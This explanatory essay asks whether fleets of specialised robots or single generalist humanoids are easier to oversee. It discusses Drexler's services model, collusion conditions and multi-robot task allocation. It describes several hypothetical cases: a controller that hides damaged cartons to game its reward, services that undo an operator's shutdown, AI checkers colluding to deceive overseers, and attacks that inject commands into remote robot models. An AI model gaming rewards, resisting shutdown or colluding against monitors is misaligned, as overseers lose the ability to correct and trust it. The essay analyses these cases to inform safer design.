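# Fleets of Specialised Robots versus Single Generalist Robots: Which Is Easier to Oversee and Contain?

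## Specialised fleets and generalist robots: what is being compared

Companies can divide physical work among specialist robots directed by software, or they can buy generalist robots and give each one whatever needs doing. A specialist robot has a body or controller built for one task or a small set of tasks. A group of robots with different abilities that work on shared jobs is called a heterogeneous fleet. A generalist robot has a body and controller meant for many unrelated tasks, including tasks that nobody specified in advance. People usually picture a generalist as a humanoid with cameras in its head.

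The two arrangements fail in different ways. A specialist can do little outside its job, which limits the harm it can do, but a fleet has many machines, many handovers between them and a layer of software on top. A generalist needs fewer handovers but will be much harder to predict. Which is easier to oversee, limit and stop depends partly on engineering and partly on which aspect of a "narrow" robot is narrow.

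### One lorry, unloaded twice

In a fleet of specialised robots that unloads cartons from a lorry and puts their contents on warehouse shelves, the first machine might be Stretch, a robot arm on a wheeled base from the American company Boston Dynamics. It grips cartons by suction and sets them on a conveyor. The maker's brochure, Boston Dynamics (2026), limits it to rectangular cardboard boxes with taped or glued flaps and sides between 6 and 36 inches (15 to 91 cm), and lists the kinds of trailer and conveyor that suit it. An older brochure, Boston Dynamics (2024), advertises a rate of 600 to 800 cases an hour and a limit of 50 pounds (23 kg) a box.

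A person then opens the cartons. Carrier robots transport the goods. Amazon's are flat machines that slide under a shelf unit, lift it and bring it to a workstation, where a robotic arm puts items into the shelf's compartments and takes them out again when customers order them. Software called a fleet manager dispatches all the robots, routes them and tracks their state.

Each step depends on the one before it, so a problem at one step creates work at another. One example is Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that reaches into crowded compartments. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that from January to March 2025 Vulcan grasped the item in 4,690 of 5,157 actual attempts, or 90.9%. About 19.4% of requests went to people because the planning failed. A failed pick can send the entire shelf unit on another trip across the floor, which adds traffic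 for the carriers.

Humanoids could, in principle, unload the same lorry. NASA's *Humanoid Robots Assist Assembly Lines* (2026) explains that they are wanted because a self-driving tugger train can pull boxes through a warehouse but cannot load or unload itself. Apollo, a humanoid from the Texan company Apptronik, can take boxes from a shelf and walk them to a pallet. In principle, three Apollos could empty the trailer, open the cartons and fill the shelves, and if one broke down, either of the others could take over its work. In a specialised fleet, the carriers have nothing to move if the unloader breaks down.

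A group of generalist humanoids is also a fleet, and it would still need a system to assign cartons and keep the robots out of each other's way. It avoids handovers between different kinds of machine, but it isn't obvious that this makes supervision easier. Although things can jam at a handover, a scanner can also log each carton there, and a person can notice if it is the wrong one.

### Body, controller and planner

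At least three parts of a robot system can each be narrow or general, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating a robot as entirely one or the other.

The body determines what a robot can physically do. A machine 20 cm high that lifts shelves cannot open a door, whatever software it runs. The controller is the software that turns sensor readings into movement. The planner breaks a job into tasks and decides which robot does what and when. In a simple system, the fleet manager also does this planning, using fixed rules.

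These parts vary separately, and a real machine can be general in one and specialised in another. Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, has a body that could do many things. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) describes Digit's work for the logistics company GXO in Georgia as moving totes, the plastic bins that warehouses use. The job is specialised, but Digit's body would let a faulty controller do much more than carry bins.

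The opposite combination is a narrow body with a broad controller. Developers can train one neural network to control many kinds of fixed arm, with different joints and grippers, each of which looks like a modest machine. Amazon has partly adopted this approach. According to 虎嗅网, its Sparrow arm uses a foundation model, a large network with broad training, so engineers need not write separate rules for every product. Fixed arms are easy to fence in, but if a hundred of them run copies of one network, they may all make the same mistake on the same day, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

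Narrow machines can also work under a general planner. In June 2026 Amazon presented a mobile warehouse robot that responds to conversational prompts (Reuters, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026). The robot still only moves things, but people can now give it a very wide range of requests. Amazon's Project Eluna is an AI agent that advises operators, who make the decisions, according to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025) on the company's own site. Akash Gupta, who runs the warehouse-software company GreyOrange, goes further in Automated Warehouse's *Humanoids in warehouses*. He wants one orchestration layer to direct sorters, shuttles, carriers and arms, and to send a humanoid when a tote tips over or a loose strap stops a sorter. Gupta sells such software, so this is a vendor's opinion, but the arrangement is plausible, and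 it fits neither side of the comparison. It resembles a hardware version of Eric Drexler's services model, in which many task-focused systems together provide general ability.

The sources do not follow these distinctions. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalist by its inputs, as an AI system with a body that takes a task instruction, for instance in ordinary language, together with data from several senses, and acts on the world. The definition doesn't require legs, so a robot arm on a table could qualify. NASA calls Apollo "general-purpose" because of its humanoid form. Automated Warehouse's *Robotics stretches beyond the container with Boston Dynamics* calls Stretch, which moves boxes, a "multipurpose robot", apparently because it does so in more than one part of the building.

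Papers on robot learning also apply the terms "generalist" and "specialist" to the vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Some researchers call a VLA a generalist because it accepts any instruction. Others train the same kind of network further on one task and call the result a specialist. A claim that "specialists are more reliable" may therefore concern a machine like Stretch or a retrained VLA, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

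A VLA also makes the boundary between planner and controller less clear. Sinha and colleagues describe the older, layered design, in which a high-level planner plans in terms that people can follow and a lower-level controller keeps the movements physically feasible. In a VLA, representations formed during training replace the boundary that engineers drew. This may well work better, but it removes a place where a person could have read the planner's instructions to the controller.

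### Oversight, containment and emergent behaviour

Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing, understand it and correct it in time. Researchers can measure this ability by planting errors in a day's work orders and counting how many the supervisors catch before the goods reach the wrong shelf. A screen that shows every robot's position helps supervisors see what the robots are doing but does little to help them understand it.

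A written plan may also help less than one would hope. Sinha and colleagues describe "reasoning-action misalignment", in which a robot produces a plausible plan and then acts against it, or does the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. Someone who only reads the plans would miss both. A second measure is therefore how often a robot's actions match its announced plan.

Containment means limits on what a system can reach or do that hold even when its controller is wrong. It can be tested by sending the motors the worst commands anyone can think of and checking whether the machine still stays out of the walkway and below its speed limit. A fence passes this test. So does a protective stop, which is a halt triggered by a safety function separate from the ordinary controller, though stopping is more complicated for a humanoid that needs power to keep its balance. An instruction to the controller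 to be careful fails by definition, because it relies on the controller.

Engineers can state such limits precisely for machines with narrow jobs. Sinha and colleagues formally define physical safety as avoiding an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its surroundings, and they credit this formulation with decades of progress and strong assurances. It works when someone can specify the subset, as with a rule that no part of the arm may cross a line while a person is there. Leaving a blanket on a space heater is also unsafe, but no list could cover every case like it. The researchers conclude that a generalist's guardrails may have to be "safety generalists" themselves, with an understanding as broad as the robot's. If they are right, containment by software gets harder as the robot becomes more capable, and the guardrails start to share the robot's weaknesses. Fences and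 force limits avoid this problem, but they cannot distinguish one object from another.

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that nobody designed and that does not appear when each member is tested alone. Testers can look for it by running each robot by itself, then running them all together, and checking the records for anything that occurs only in the second run, such as a ring of carriers in which each waits for the next to move. Sinha and colleagues also apply the term to the parts of a single layered robot. They write that mismatches in representation or timing between planner and controller can produce unsafe behaviour that neither part would generate in isolation. A generalist with a layered design can thus surprise its makers as a fleet can, which weakens the idea that one machine is automatically easier to test than twenty.

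### Four sources of harm

When people call one arrangement safer than the other, they often have different harms in mind. There are at least four.

The oldest risk is a physical accident, such as a carton falling on someone or an arm swinging into a worker. Specialisation gives little protection against such accidents. The robot Stretch, for example, does one kind of work but weighs 1,300 kg.

A wrong plan can do harm even if every machine carries out its part perfectly. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot told to clean a kitchen but not told to avoid mixing bleach with ammonia. In a warehouse, a planner might store the two side by side because there was space, which would be dangerous even if the carriers and the arm made no mistakes. This kind of error depends on how open-ended the job is and hardly at all on the robot's shape, so a fleet of very narrow machines under a general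 planner is as exposed to it as a humanoid.

Misuse and intrusion involve a person who wants the harm or does not mind it. Sinha and colleagues argue that robots with more skills can be abused in more ways, because developers train them to follow free-form instructions, which can include harmful ones. They also describe attacks that bypass the instructions. Many robot models are too large to run on the robot and depend on a remote computer, so an attacker on the connection could send movement commands or edit a warning sign out of the camera image. An attacker can do less with each robot in a specialised fleet, but one who took over the fleet manager could command them all.

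The last source is a controller that pursues something its makers did not intend. Suppose training rewarded an unloading robot for an empty trailer, and it learned to push damaged cartons under the conveyor, where the camera does not reach. This is easy to confuse with a wrong plan. A rough test is whether more information would help. A planner that did not know about the ammonia will do better once someone tells it, but the controller that hides cartons does not lack information. Sinha and colleagues include power seeking, deception and collusion in this category and warn that robots could gather material resources or alter their surroundings to reduce oversight. Their evidence comes from language models and simple learning experiments, and they report no deployed robot that has done this. That is somewhat reassuring, but robots with the necessary abilities have not been in use for long.

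Their own taxonomy differs slightly, separating contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors. "Misalignment" covers both a robot that crushes a bag of crisps by gripping too hard and one that considers cutting a building's power at the wrong moment. This category is too broad for comparing fleets with generalists, because the first problem calls for a force limit, while the second calls for a better plan or a locked switch room.

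### What is at work in late 2026

Purpose-built machines do nearly all robot work. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports a stock of 5 million industrial robots in 2025, with more than 600,000 new ones that year. Outside factories, the federation counted 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025, in a release republished by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The count draws on a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true total is probably higher. According to 虎嗅网, Amazon alone has more than a million robots, most of them for transport and only a few thousand of them arms that pick up goods or parcels. Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have unloaded over 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch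 robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026).

Counts of humanoids differ mainly because people count different things. The federation's 2025 figure of about 7,000 covers only machines taller than 140 cm and intended for commercial use beyond research and entertainment. The federation adds that most current applications "remain specialized" and often need a remote human operator. In an investment blog post, Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), LinkerBot founder Alex Zhou estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids of all kinds that year, but that only a few thousand actually work. Numbers are rising fast, and *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports more shipments in half a year than Zhou's estimate for all of 2025, though the two may not count the same machines.

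The best-documented humanoid job is Digit's at GXO, where it has moved more than 100,000 totes since 2024. Stretch robots unload about that many boxes in a day. These figures don't compare individual robots, since Agility lists three Digits at GXO and the Stretch fleet is surely much larger, but they show how much more experience there is with the specialised machines. A bigger problem for oversight is that no company publishes the share of humanoid tasks that need a person's help, a figure Nexithon Technologies looked for and did not find. For Vulcan, by contrast, there is a three-month record of how often the work went back to people.

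The large humanoid fleets are still only planned. GXO and Agility plan to put Digit robots in two more American sites from early 2027. GXO and Apptronik will test Apollo from 2027 in picking, packing, sorting, and moving cases and totes. If the robots meet agreed safety and productivity targets, the companies plan to deploy up to 1,000 of them over four years, starting in North America in late 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids but expects one in a couple of years.

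## The argument for building general ability out of narrow services

Companies presumably buy specialist robots because the machines work and pay for themselves. The fullest argument that dividing up work this way is also safer comes from a report about software, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that developers can get general ability from many task-focused AI systems without building one system that does everything.

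Drexler was arguing against a view common among AI safety researchers at the time, that AI development ends in a single agent that can do any task, pursues goals in the wider world and rewrites itself to become more capable. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a growing collection of systems that each do a job on request, and some of those jobs are building more systems. He intends "comprehensive" to cover as much as the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the disagreement is about how to organise that ability.

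### From bounded tasks to general ability

The report's forty short sections overlap a good deal, and Drexler never sets out the argument as a proof. A fair reconstruction has four premises:

1. Complex work divides into bounded tasks, which have a limited scope and come to an end.
2. Task-focused systems can together cover all of these tasks, including the task of building a system for a new one.
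3. Developers can test, limit and check such systems separately.
4. One general agent would add risk without offering anything of value that the services lack.

If all of this holds, nobody has a good practical reason to build the agent.

The evidence that work can be divided among specialists comes mostly from human organisations. Companies give people different jobs and so achieve what no employee could alone, as Adam Smith observed of pin-making. Organic chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers can train in parallel because most of what each group learns is irrelevant to the others. Their coordinator needs to know only a little of each subject. Drexler argues that an all-purpose system would have to reproduce the same divisions internally, where nobody could see them.

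He also cites a 2017 translation network in which one component passes fragments of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts start with the same design and specialise during training without anyone assigning them subjects, which suggests that neural networks readily divide labour. But the example is awkward for him, because a supervisor gains very little from a division of labour that people can't understand, and these experts specialised in what he calls "peculiar" aspects of grammar and meaning that no engineer would have listed as jobs.

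To explain how narrow systems could cover every task, Drexler imagines a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile covering part of this space, and broader services are larger tiles. Software could represent both tasks and services as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and send each request to the service whose vector is closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. Alibaba already uses a similar method to match customers to products among billions of items. If a request falls in a gap between tiles, a development service trains a new service to fill it. The development service is therefore a very large tile itself, but it is slow and expensive the first time it handles a new kind of request.

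A service that is "narrow" in this sense has a bounded task but can contain a very broad model. A translation system would benefit from knowing chemistry, history and psychology, yet it still just takes in text, outputs text and stops. Similarly, Amazon's fixed Sparrow arm runs on a broadly trained network.

The last premise is that people value AI for particular results, such as a self-driving car or a spacecraft design, and that no single result requires every competence at once. Drexler therefore sees no compelling commercial or military reason to combine all competences in one agent, although he expects some people to try out of scientific curiosity and old ambitions.

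### Where developers can intervene

The case for testing and limiting services, such as one that plans how to stack pallets, depends on a list of points where developers have control.

Developers control what information the service has by choosing what it learns in training and what it receives with each request. It needs the size and weight of every carton, but not customers' names or the staff rota. Developers can also compress a large model into a small one, which limits how much information it can hold. They can restart the service from the same saved state after every pallet, so that it keeps no memory from one job to the next.

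Engineers can also limit computing resources. A tight limit leaves the stacking service little capacity for anything except stacking, and Drexler adds that training for speed and economy tends to remove whatever doesn't help with the task. Combining separate services can further restrict what each one does. The stacking service can't order cartons or move robots if other services do those jobs and accept only certain kinds of message from it. Engineers can record the messages, compare the answers of duplicate components, and monitor the system's internal processes as it runs.

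The main advantage of these controls is that they can work even when nobody understands the network's internal representations. Engineers can't yet read a large network the way they read a circuit diagram, and won't be able to for a long time. Drexler presents the controls as options but reports no experiment in which developers limited a service in these ways and then tried hard to make it exceed its job.

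He also expects testing components separately to give clearer results. An agent with its own goals might behave well because it is being tested, whereas a component that only predicts human preferences has no such incentive. This seems right if the component has no hidden goals, but that is part of what the testers wanted to find out.

### Why collusion might be fragile

With separate systems, people can also use one to check another. Engineers routinely compare several proposals, send designs to independent reviewers and have one team attack what another has built. These checks depend on the checkers being independent. A familiar objection is that very capable AI systems would recognise the arrangement and cooperate to deceive the people running it.

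Drexler replies that collusion depends on conditions, most of which designers choose. He published a list of these conditions in 2019, though he recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urging him to publish the basic idea around 1990. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) restates the list and adds communication as a separate condition.

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
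|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | there are few | there are many |
| Effect of a defector | partial collusion is enough | one defector ruins it |
| Similarity | they share histories and objectives | histories differ and objectives conflict |
| Communication | any pair can exchange information | messages pass through a few fixed channels |
| Decisions | they repeat, and everyone's actions are visible | each is a single move, and most actions are hidden |
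| Knowledge | all the systems know these circumstances | many of them do not |

Developers would often choose the right-hand column anyway. Suppose five services propose stacking plans and three others look for faults. The company wants several proposers to get better plans, and different critics because they notice different faults. Any one critic can expose a bad plan. If all eight services start afresh with each pallet and receive only the data for that pallet, they have no record of earlier cooperation to reciprocate and little information about one another. Drexler concludes that adding untrustworthy components to a well-designed system can make it safer.

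The standard counter-argument is that a group of systems much cleverer than their designers, which would all gain by cooperating, may find a way to collude that the designers never considered. They might not even need to communicate, since each could work out what the others were likely to do. Drexler answers in a footnote that systems this clever would also infer that some of the others had different knowledge and opposing roles, and would recognise that joint deception was risky. He quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had remarked that the argument for robust collusion makes many implicit assumptions and that nobody had spelled the argument out.

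The complaint is reasonable, but the table isn't a proof either. It is most convincing for a large group of quite different, moderately capable systems, and unconvincing for two copies of one model that check each other's work. The condition on communication helps only if the channels designers think they have closed are actually closed.

### No bright line

Drexler claims only that the services model mitigates the problem of controlling AGI. Services that can build any AI system make a dangerous agent easier to build, and he thinks somebody probably will build one unless others actively prevent it. Better services would also help malicious people. His most important concession is that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, so a company that buys a collection of services can't conclude from the label that it has no agent.

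He also warns that coupled services may develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He gives no worked example, but it's easy to construct one. Suppose a warehouse has three sensible services: one keeps the robots charged, another moves work away from stopped machines, and a third restarts failed software. When an operator tries to switch off part of the fleet, the services treat the shutdown as a fault and undo it, although no component has the goal of staying on.

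Drexler calls tendencies like this "tropisms". They arise from local incentives, much as a plant turns towards light. He thinks it is a mistake to attribute a will to such a system, just as it would be for an economy or an ecosystem. He is probably right, but the tendency can still stop the operator's switch from working. He asks for research on both how to design stable and transparent combinations of services and what agent-like systems do, so that designers know what to look for. He also worries about deliberate cases, and says that adaptive agents built to pursue open-ended goals, such as making money, raise particularly difficult problems.

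### Ngo's dilemma

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing his objections. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

Some tasks don't divide well into separate services. Ngo gives his own essay as an example. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly, and he couldn't see how one service would do the understanding while another did the writing. He objects only to modules whose roles people must specify, or at least understand, because training that lets a network find its own internal structure tends to give better results. Without that requirement, he points out, each lobe of the human brain would count as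 a "service", and the combination could be as dangerous as any agent.

Training a whole system at once works well for one task, but Drexler doubted that it would make sense for a system that both drives and holds witty conversations. He also argued that components trained on their own subject generalise better. For example, a driving system may rarely see a child run after a ball, but a component that models people could have learned about it from playgrounds.

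Developments since 2019 have favoured Ngo's view on this point. Single language models converse, translate and write programs, and they learned much of this together. The playground example still partly applies, since broad training does help with rare events, but a single model now often has that breadth.

Ngo's other main worry is the service that combines the rest. It would need a broad understanding of the world to assign work in unfamiliar situations, and it would need to operate over long periods to carry out complex plans. If it were goal-directed, it could use all the other services for its own ends. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build it out of bounded services too, but then the question is whether that version could compete.

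Drexler later proposed roughly this in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which divides the overseer's job. Several AI systems compete to propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other systems, specialised agents carry out parts of the chosen plan within a budget and schedule, and separate monitors report back to the people. Drexler had already argued for "open agencies" of this kind in place of opaque, unitary agents. The design prevents any one system from deciding everything, provided that people keep making the choices.

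Ngo doubts that they will. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice is an unnecessary expense, and a company that removes people for efficiency may end up with one consolidated system instructed to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Like Drexler, Ngo expects services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI, and he thinks a superintelligence made of services is significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified one.

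### Pressure to let the system act

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues more broadly that safe, limited AI is unstable. The essay addresses AI that only supplies information and leaves every action to people, like a navigation app that suggests a route but doesn't drive.

His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a step takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and can't be shortened, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*f* times as fast. When a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. Suppose a warehouse planner takes one second to propose an order and a supervisor takes nine seconds to approve it. An instant planner would cut the total from ten seconds to nine, while removing the supervisor would cut it to one.

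The supervisor may also stop being useful, because people who mostly approve good suggestions lose the skill to recognise a bad one. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Branwen adds that systems which act will also learn better. A collection of random robot-arm movements would contain hardly any successful grips, because a grip requires a long and precise sequence, so a system that learned only from those recordings would have almost nothing to imitate. A system that can try its best movement, see what happens and adjust will eventually pick something up. He also offers a short proof that agents can match tools. An agent can always choose to only give information,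 so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool on any problem.

Much of this is compatible with the services model, which includes agents among its products. Drexler doesn't object to an arm that learns by trial and error, but in his picture it learns during development, and the company then installs a network that no longer changes. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his essays, he argues that bounded tasks don't give a system reasons to gather resources or preserve itself, because finishing a job on time and within budget rewards using less. He grants that developers must still deal with training that rewards the wrong thing, with deceptive behaviour and with situations unlike those in training.

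The main disagreement is over how much people will keep deciding. Drexler separates tactical choices, where speed is often critical, from strategic ones, where quality matters more and senior people will want to keep their authority. This is plausible for a company's board, but almost every decision in a warehouse is tactical, and nobody is going to approve each movement of an arm or each turn of a carrier. People can realistically decide on goals, rules and exceptions, and even exceptions become a burden when there are enough of them. Branwen lists factors that may slow the trend, including regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about correlated failures such as a hacked drone fleet. All of them apply more strongly to machines that can injure people than to software that recommends videos.

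### Services with a common ancestor

Another objection became obvious only after the report came out. Developers now train one general model at great expense and adapt it to particular tasks with a little further training, known as fine-tuning. They have found this cheaper than training a separate model for each task, the approach it was natural to expect in 2019. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) concedes that he had "no idea" how strong and general language models would become. His report came out before GPT-2, the OpenAI model that first drew wide attention to language models.

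If most services are built from a few general models, a flaw in one of those models may turn up in services throughout the economy. This weakens the premise about separate checking. A stacking service and its critic may have different names, owners and instructions but still share nearly all of their training (a common history, in the terms of the collusion table). Even without conspiring, two systems with the same blind spot will both pass the same bad plan. One advantage of relying on a few general models is that inspectors know where to look and a developer can repair some faults at the source.

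Drexler's economic argument for specialisation is a partial reply. Training cost grows roughly with the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network) multiplied by the amount of training data. Developers get the best results when they increase the data in proportion to the parameters, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size. A model with 50 billion parameters is a tenth the size of one with 500 billion and costs about a hundredth as much to train. The budget for one large model would therefore pay for 100 of the smaller ones, with 10 times as many parameters in total, or for 10,000 models of 5 billion parameters each, with 100 times as many in total.

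If different groups trained these specialists from scratch on different data, the specialists would no longer share a common ancestor. But the calculation covers only computing. Drexler explains that the rest is expensive because someone has to decide where specialisation makes sense, select the data and judge the results, and people who know cardiology or materials science rarely know how to train networks. For now, such experts can fine-tune existing models, which is how services come to share an ancestor. Drexler expects AI assistance to help them train their own base models later, but the objection holds until that happens on a large scale.

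### Generality as a specialised job

*Orchestrating Intelligence* also revises the services model by giving general models a place in it as coordinators. A large model interprets the request, keeps track of the context and calls on specialists, much as a main contractor directs suppliers. Generality itself becomes a specialty, in Drexler's phrase. His main example is Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford, in which a language model uses 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

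An orchestrator needs enough knowledge to make the right requests, but it can leave most of the detail to specialists. Drexler sees this as an opportunity for control. Developers could filter the orchestrator's training data, limit its access to selected resources, restrict how specialists interact and watch for unusual patterns of coordination.

He also admits that an orchestrator "could direct enormous AI resources while in itself having minimal capabilities", and that novel combinations of safe components can create new risks. Testers who examined the orchestrator alone could therefore find that it can do very little, and learn almost nothing about what it could do with those resources. Such an orchestrator also resembles the overseer that worried Ngo, but it is part of Drexler's own design.

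Drexler praises orchestrated systems for their explicit interfaces, where people can see one component instruct another. Yet he also expects models to stop exchanging text and pass vectors directly, because this is more efficient. That would make oversight harder, since people can read a message such as "move the pallet to bay 4" but would need further tools to interpret a list of several thousand numbers. Developers could forbid such channels, with some loss of performance, but Drexler doesn't discuss whether they would.

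His evidence that industry has already reorganised this way is also thin. He discloses in a footnote that his survey of companies is an AI-written summary of another AI's research, and he asks readers not to cite its details as facts. The general trend he describes has held up well enough, but the essay is best read as an argument about design.

### What changes when services have bodies

The premise that work divides into bounded tasks applies easily to robots. Warehouses already divide work this way, and physical tasks often have visible boundaries, such as the moment a carton reaches the conveyor. Covering every task is much harder. Developers can copy a trained network almost for free, but each additional machine costs money, takes up floor space and needs repairs. A development service can cover a missing task only if an existing robot is physically able to do it.

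Ngo argued that if many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to combine them, which weakens the claim that general agents offer no compelling value. His argument is stronger for hands and legs than for software, because many rare jobs, such as picking up a fallen tote or freeing a loose strap, would not justify a machine each, but one humanoid might do them all. The humanoid wouldn't necessarily need a general planner or open-ended goals, so a company could accept Ngo's argument for robot bodies and still follow Drexler on software.

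A robot's body, however, can help contain it in a way that isn't possible for a software service. A short arm bolted to the floor can't reach the walkway, and a weak motor can't crush a hand, whatever the controller does. These limits don't depend on anyone trusting or understanding the network, which is what Drexler wanted from his controls.

Some software controls are weaker for robots. Developers can withhold the staff rota from a text service, but a camera above an aisle records whoever walks past. Restarting a controller from a saved state clears its memory but doesn't undo physical damage, such as a broken jar. Limits on computing depend on the kind of controller. *Orchestrating Intelligence* puts the strongest robot-control models at no more than about 0.1 billion parameters, which is small enough to confine to the robot. The larger models that Sinha and colleagues describe can't be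 confined this way because they depend on a remote computer.

Mutual checking works for plans but much less well for movements. Three critics can examine a stacking plan before any robot moves, but they can't review a movement in time to stop an arm that is about to hit someone. A check at that speed has to be simple, more like a protective stop than a debate. Robots on a shared floor also make repeated decisions in view of one another, often as copies of the same software, conditions that Drexler lists as favourable to collusion. They can also affect one another by moving objects, which no rule about network messages prevents. Collusion is a concern for the planner and the software that is supposed to watch it, rather than for carriers that only follow routes. A company that wants independent checks should therefore at least avoid building the planner and its monitor on the same model.

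Fleet learning, as Drexler himself describes it, makes it harder to keep machines independent of one another. Drexler points out that self-driving cars learn collectively. If *N* cars send their experience to one development centre, they gather a given amount of it in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and each car bears 1/*N* of the training cost. The centre can test an update before release and correct a new error in every car at once. Warehouse robots could have these safety benefits too. But every machine then has the same history, which makes common-cause failures more likely.

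Physical limits are least useful against mistakes by the orchestrator, which plans the robots' work. Limits on reach and force apply to each robot separately, so they can't prevent a wrong plan such as storing bleach beside ammonia. Preventing such a plan requires a restriction on what the orchestrator may order, or a separate check of the orders to all the robots together.

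## How tasks are assigned to robots with different abilities

Before a fleet can unload a lorry, software has to decide which robot does which job, a step roboticists call multi-robot task allocation. This is a good point to catch a wrong plan, because the software has turned a general instruction into a list of orders for particular robots, which a person can read before anything moves. The software also needs a table of what each robot can do, and a supervisor can use it to see roughly which robots could do damage and which have no replacement. Routing the robots across the floor is a separate problem that comes afterwards.

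### From single tasks to schedules

Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, proposed the classification that much of the field still uses. They define a task as a part of the overall job that a robot can complete independently of the other parts, and they classify problems by three properties:

- A single-task robot does one task at a time, while a multi-task robot can do several at once.
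- A single-robot task needs exactly one robot, while a multi-robot task needs several.
- In instantaneous assignment, software matches robots to tasks using only what it knows now. In time-extended assignment, it also has information about later tasks and can build a schedule.

These properties give eight combinations, which differ greatly in difficulty.

| Robots | Tasks | Assignment | Example | Exact solution |
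|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | Single-robot | Instantaneous | Three carriers each fetch one shelf unit now | Fast |
| Single-task | Single-robot | Time-extended | Three carriers share forty trips over a shift | NP-hard |
| Single-task | Multi-robot | Instantaneous | Pairs of robots lift long crates | NP-hard |
| Single-task | Multi-robot | Time-extended | Teams of different sizes deliver packages to a timetable | NP-hard |
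| Multi-task | Single-robot | Either | A patrol robot watches for smoke and open doors at once | NP-hard |
| Multi-task | Multi-robot | Either | Several patrol robots do so with overlapping areas | NP-hard |

"NP-hard" means that no known exact method stays reasonably fast on every case as the problem grows. Three robots can divide and order ten tasks in about 240 million ways, and an eleventh task multiplies that number by 13. Planners therefore usually use approximate methods. For example, *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (Calvo and Capitán, 2024) presents a fast method for scheduling inspection drones that must recharge, hand work to one another and sometimes work in groups. The paper compares this method with exact solutions only on small problems. For a large fleet, a supervisor usually can't find out how far the schedule is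 from the best one.

Specialisation can make it easier to form teams. Twenty identical robots can form 190 pairs. If a crate needs one lifter and one gripper, and the fleet has two lifters and three grippers, software has only six pairs to consider. Gerkey and Matarić expect approximate methods for problems with overlapping teams to work best where differences in ability or long distances limit the possible teams. The same methods would tend to be slow and give poor results with equally skilled robots in one place.

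Their classification assumes that tasks are independent, which isn't true of unloading a lorry, since nobody can shelve a carton's contents until the carton has been opened. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* (Korsah, Stentz and Dias, 2013) therefore added a scale of dependencies, which *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (Aziz, Pal and colleagues, 2022) summarises in four levels. The lowest is no dependency. With an in-schedule dependency, the value of a task depends on the same robot's other tasks, as when a trip to bay 4 takes little extra time because the carrier is already going to bay 3. With a cross-schedule dependency, it depends on other robots' schedules, as when an arm can't start until a carrier arrives. With complex dependencies, the software must also choose among several ways of splitting up the job. Miloradovic and Papadopoulos work on a particularly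 difficult case that combines multi-task robots, multi-robot tasks, cross-schedule dependencies and a required order of tasks.

A specialised fleet creates many cross-schedule dependencies, because each carton passes through several machines. A generalist that unloads, opens and shelves the same carton has mostly in-schedule dependencies, so a supervisor can trace delays more easily by checking one robot's schedule. In a specialised fleet, an arm may stand idle because of a carrier at the other end of the building.

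### The basic assignment problem

In the simplest version of the problem, each robot gets one task. The assignment starts from a table of values, which Gerkey and Matarić call utilities. A robot's value for a task is the expected quality of its work minus the time, power and other resources it is expected to use, with both measured on the same scale. The value is zero if the robot can't do the task, or if the resource use would equal or exceed the quality.

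Let *U*ᵢⱼ be the value of robot *i* at task *j*, and let *w*ⱼ be the priority of the task. The variable *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if robot *i* gets task *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The software chooses these ones and zeros to

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *U*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

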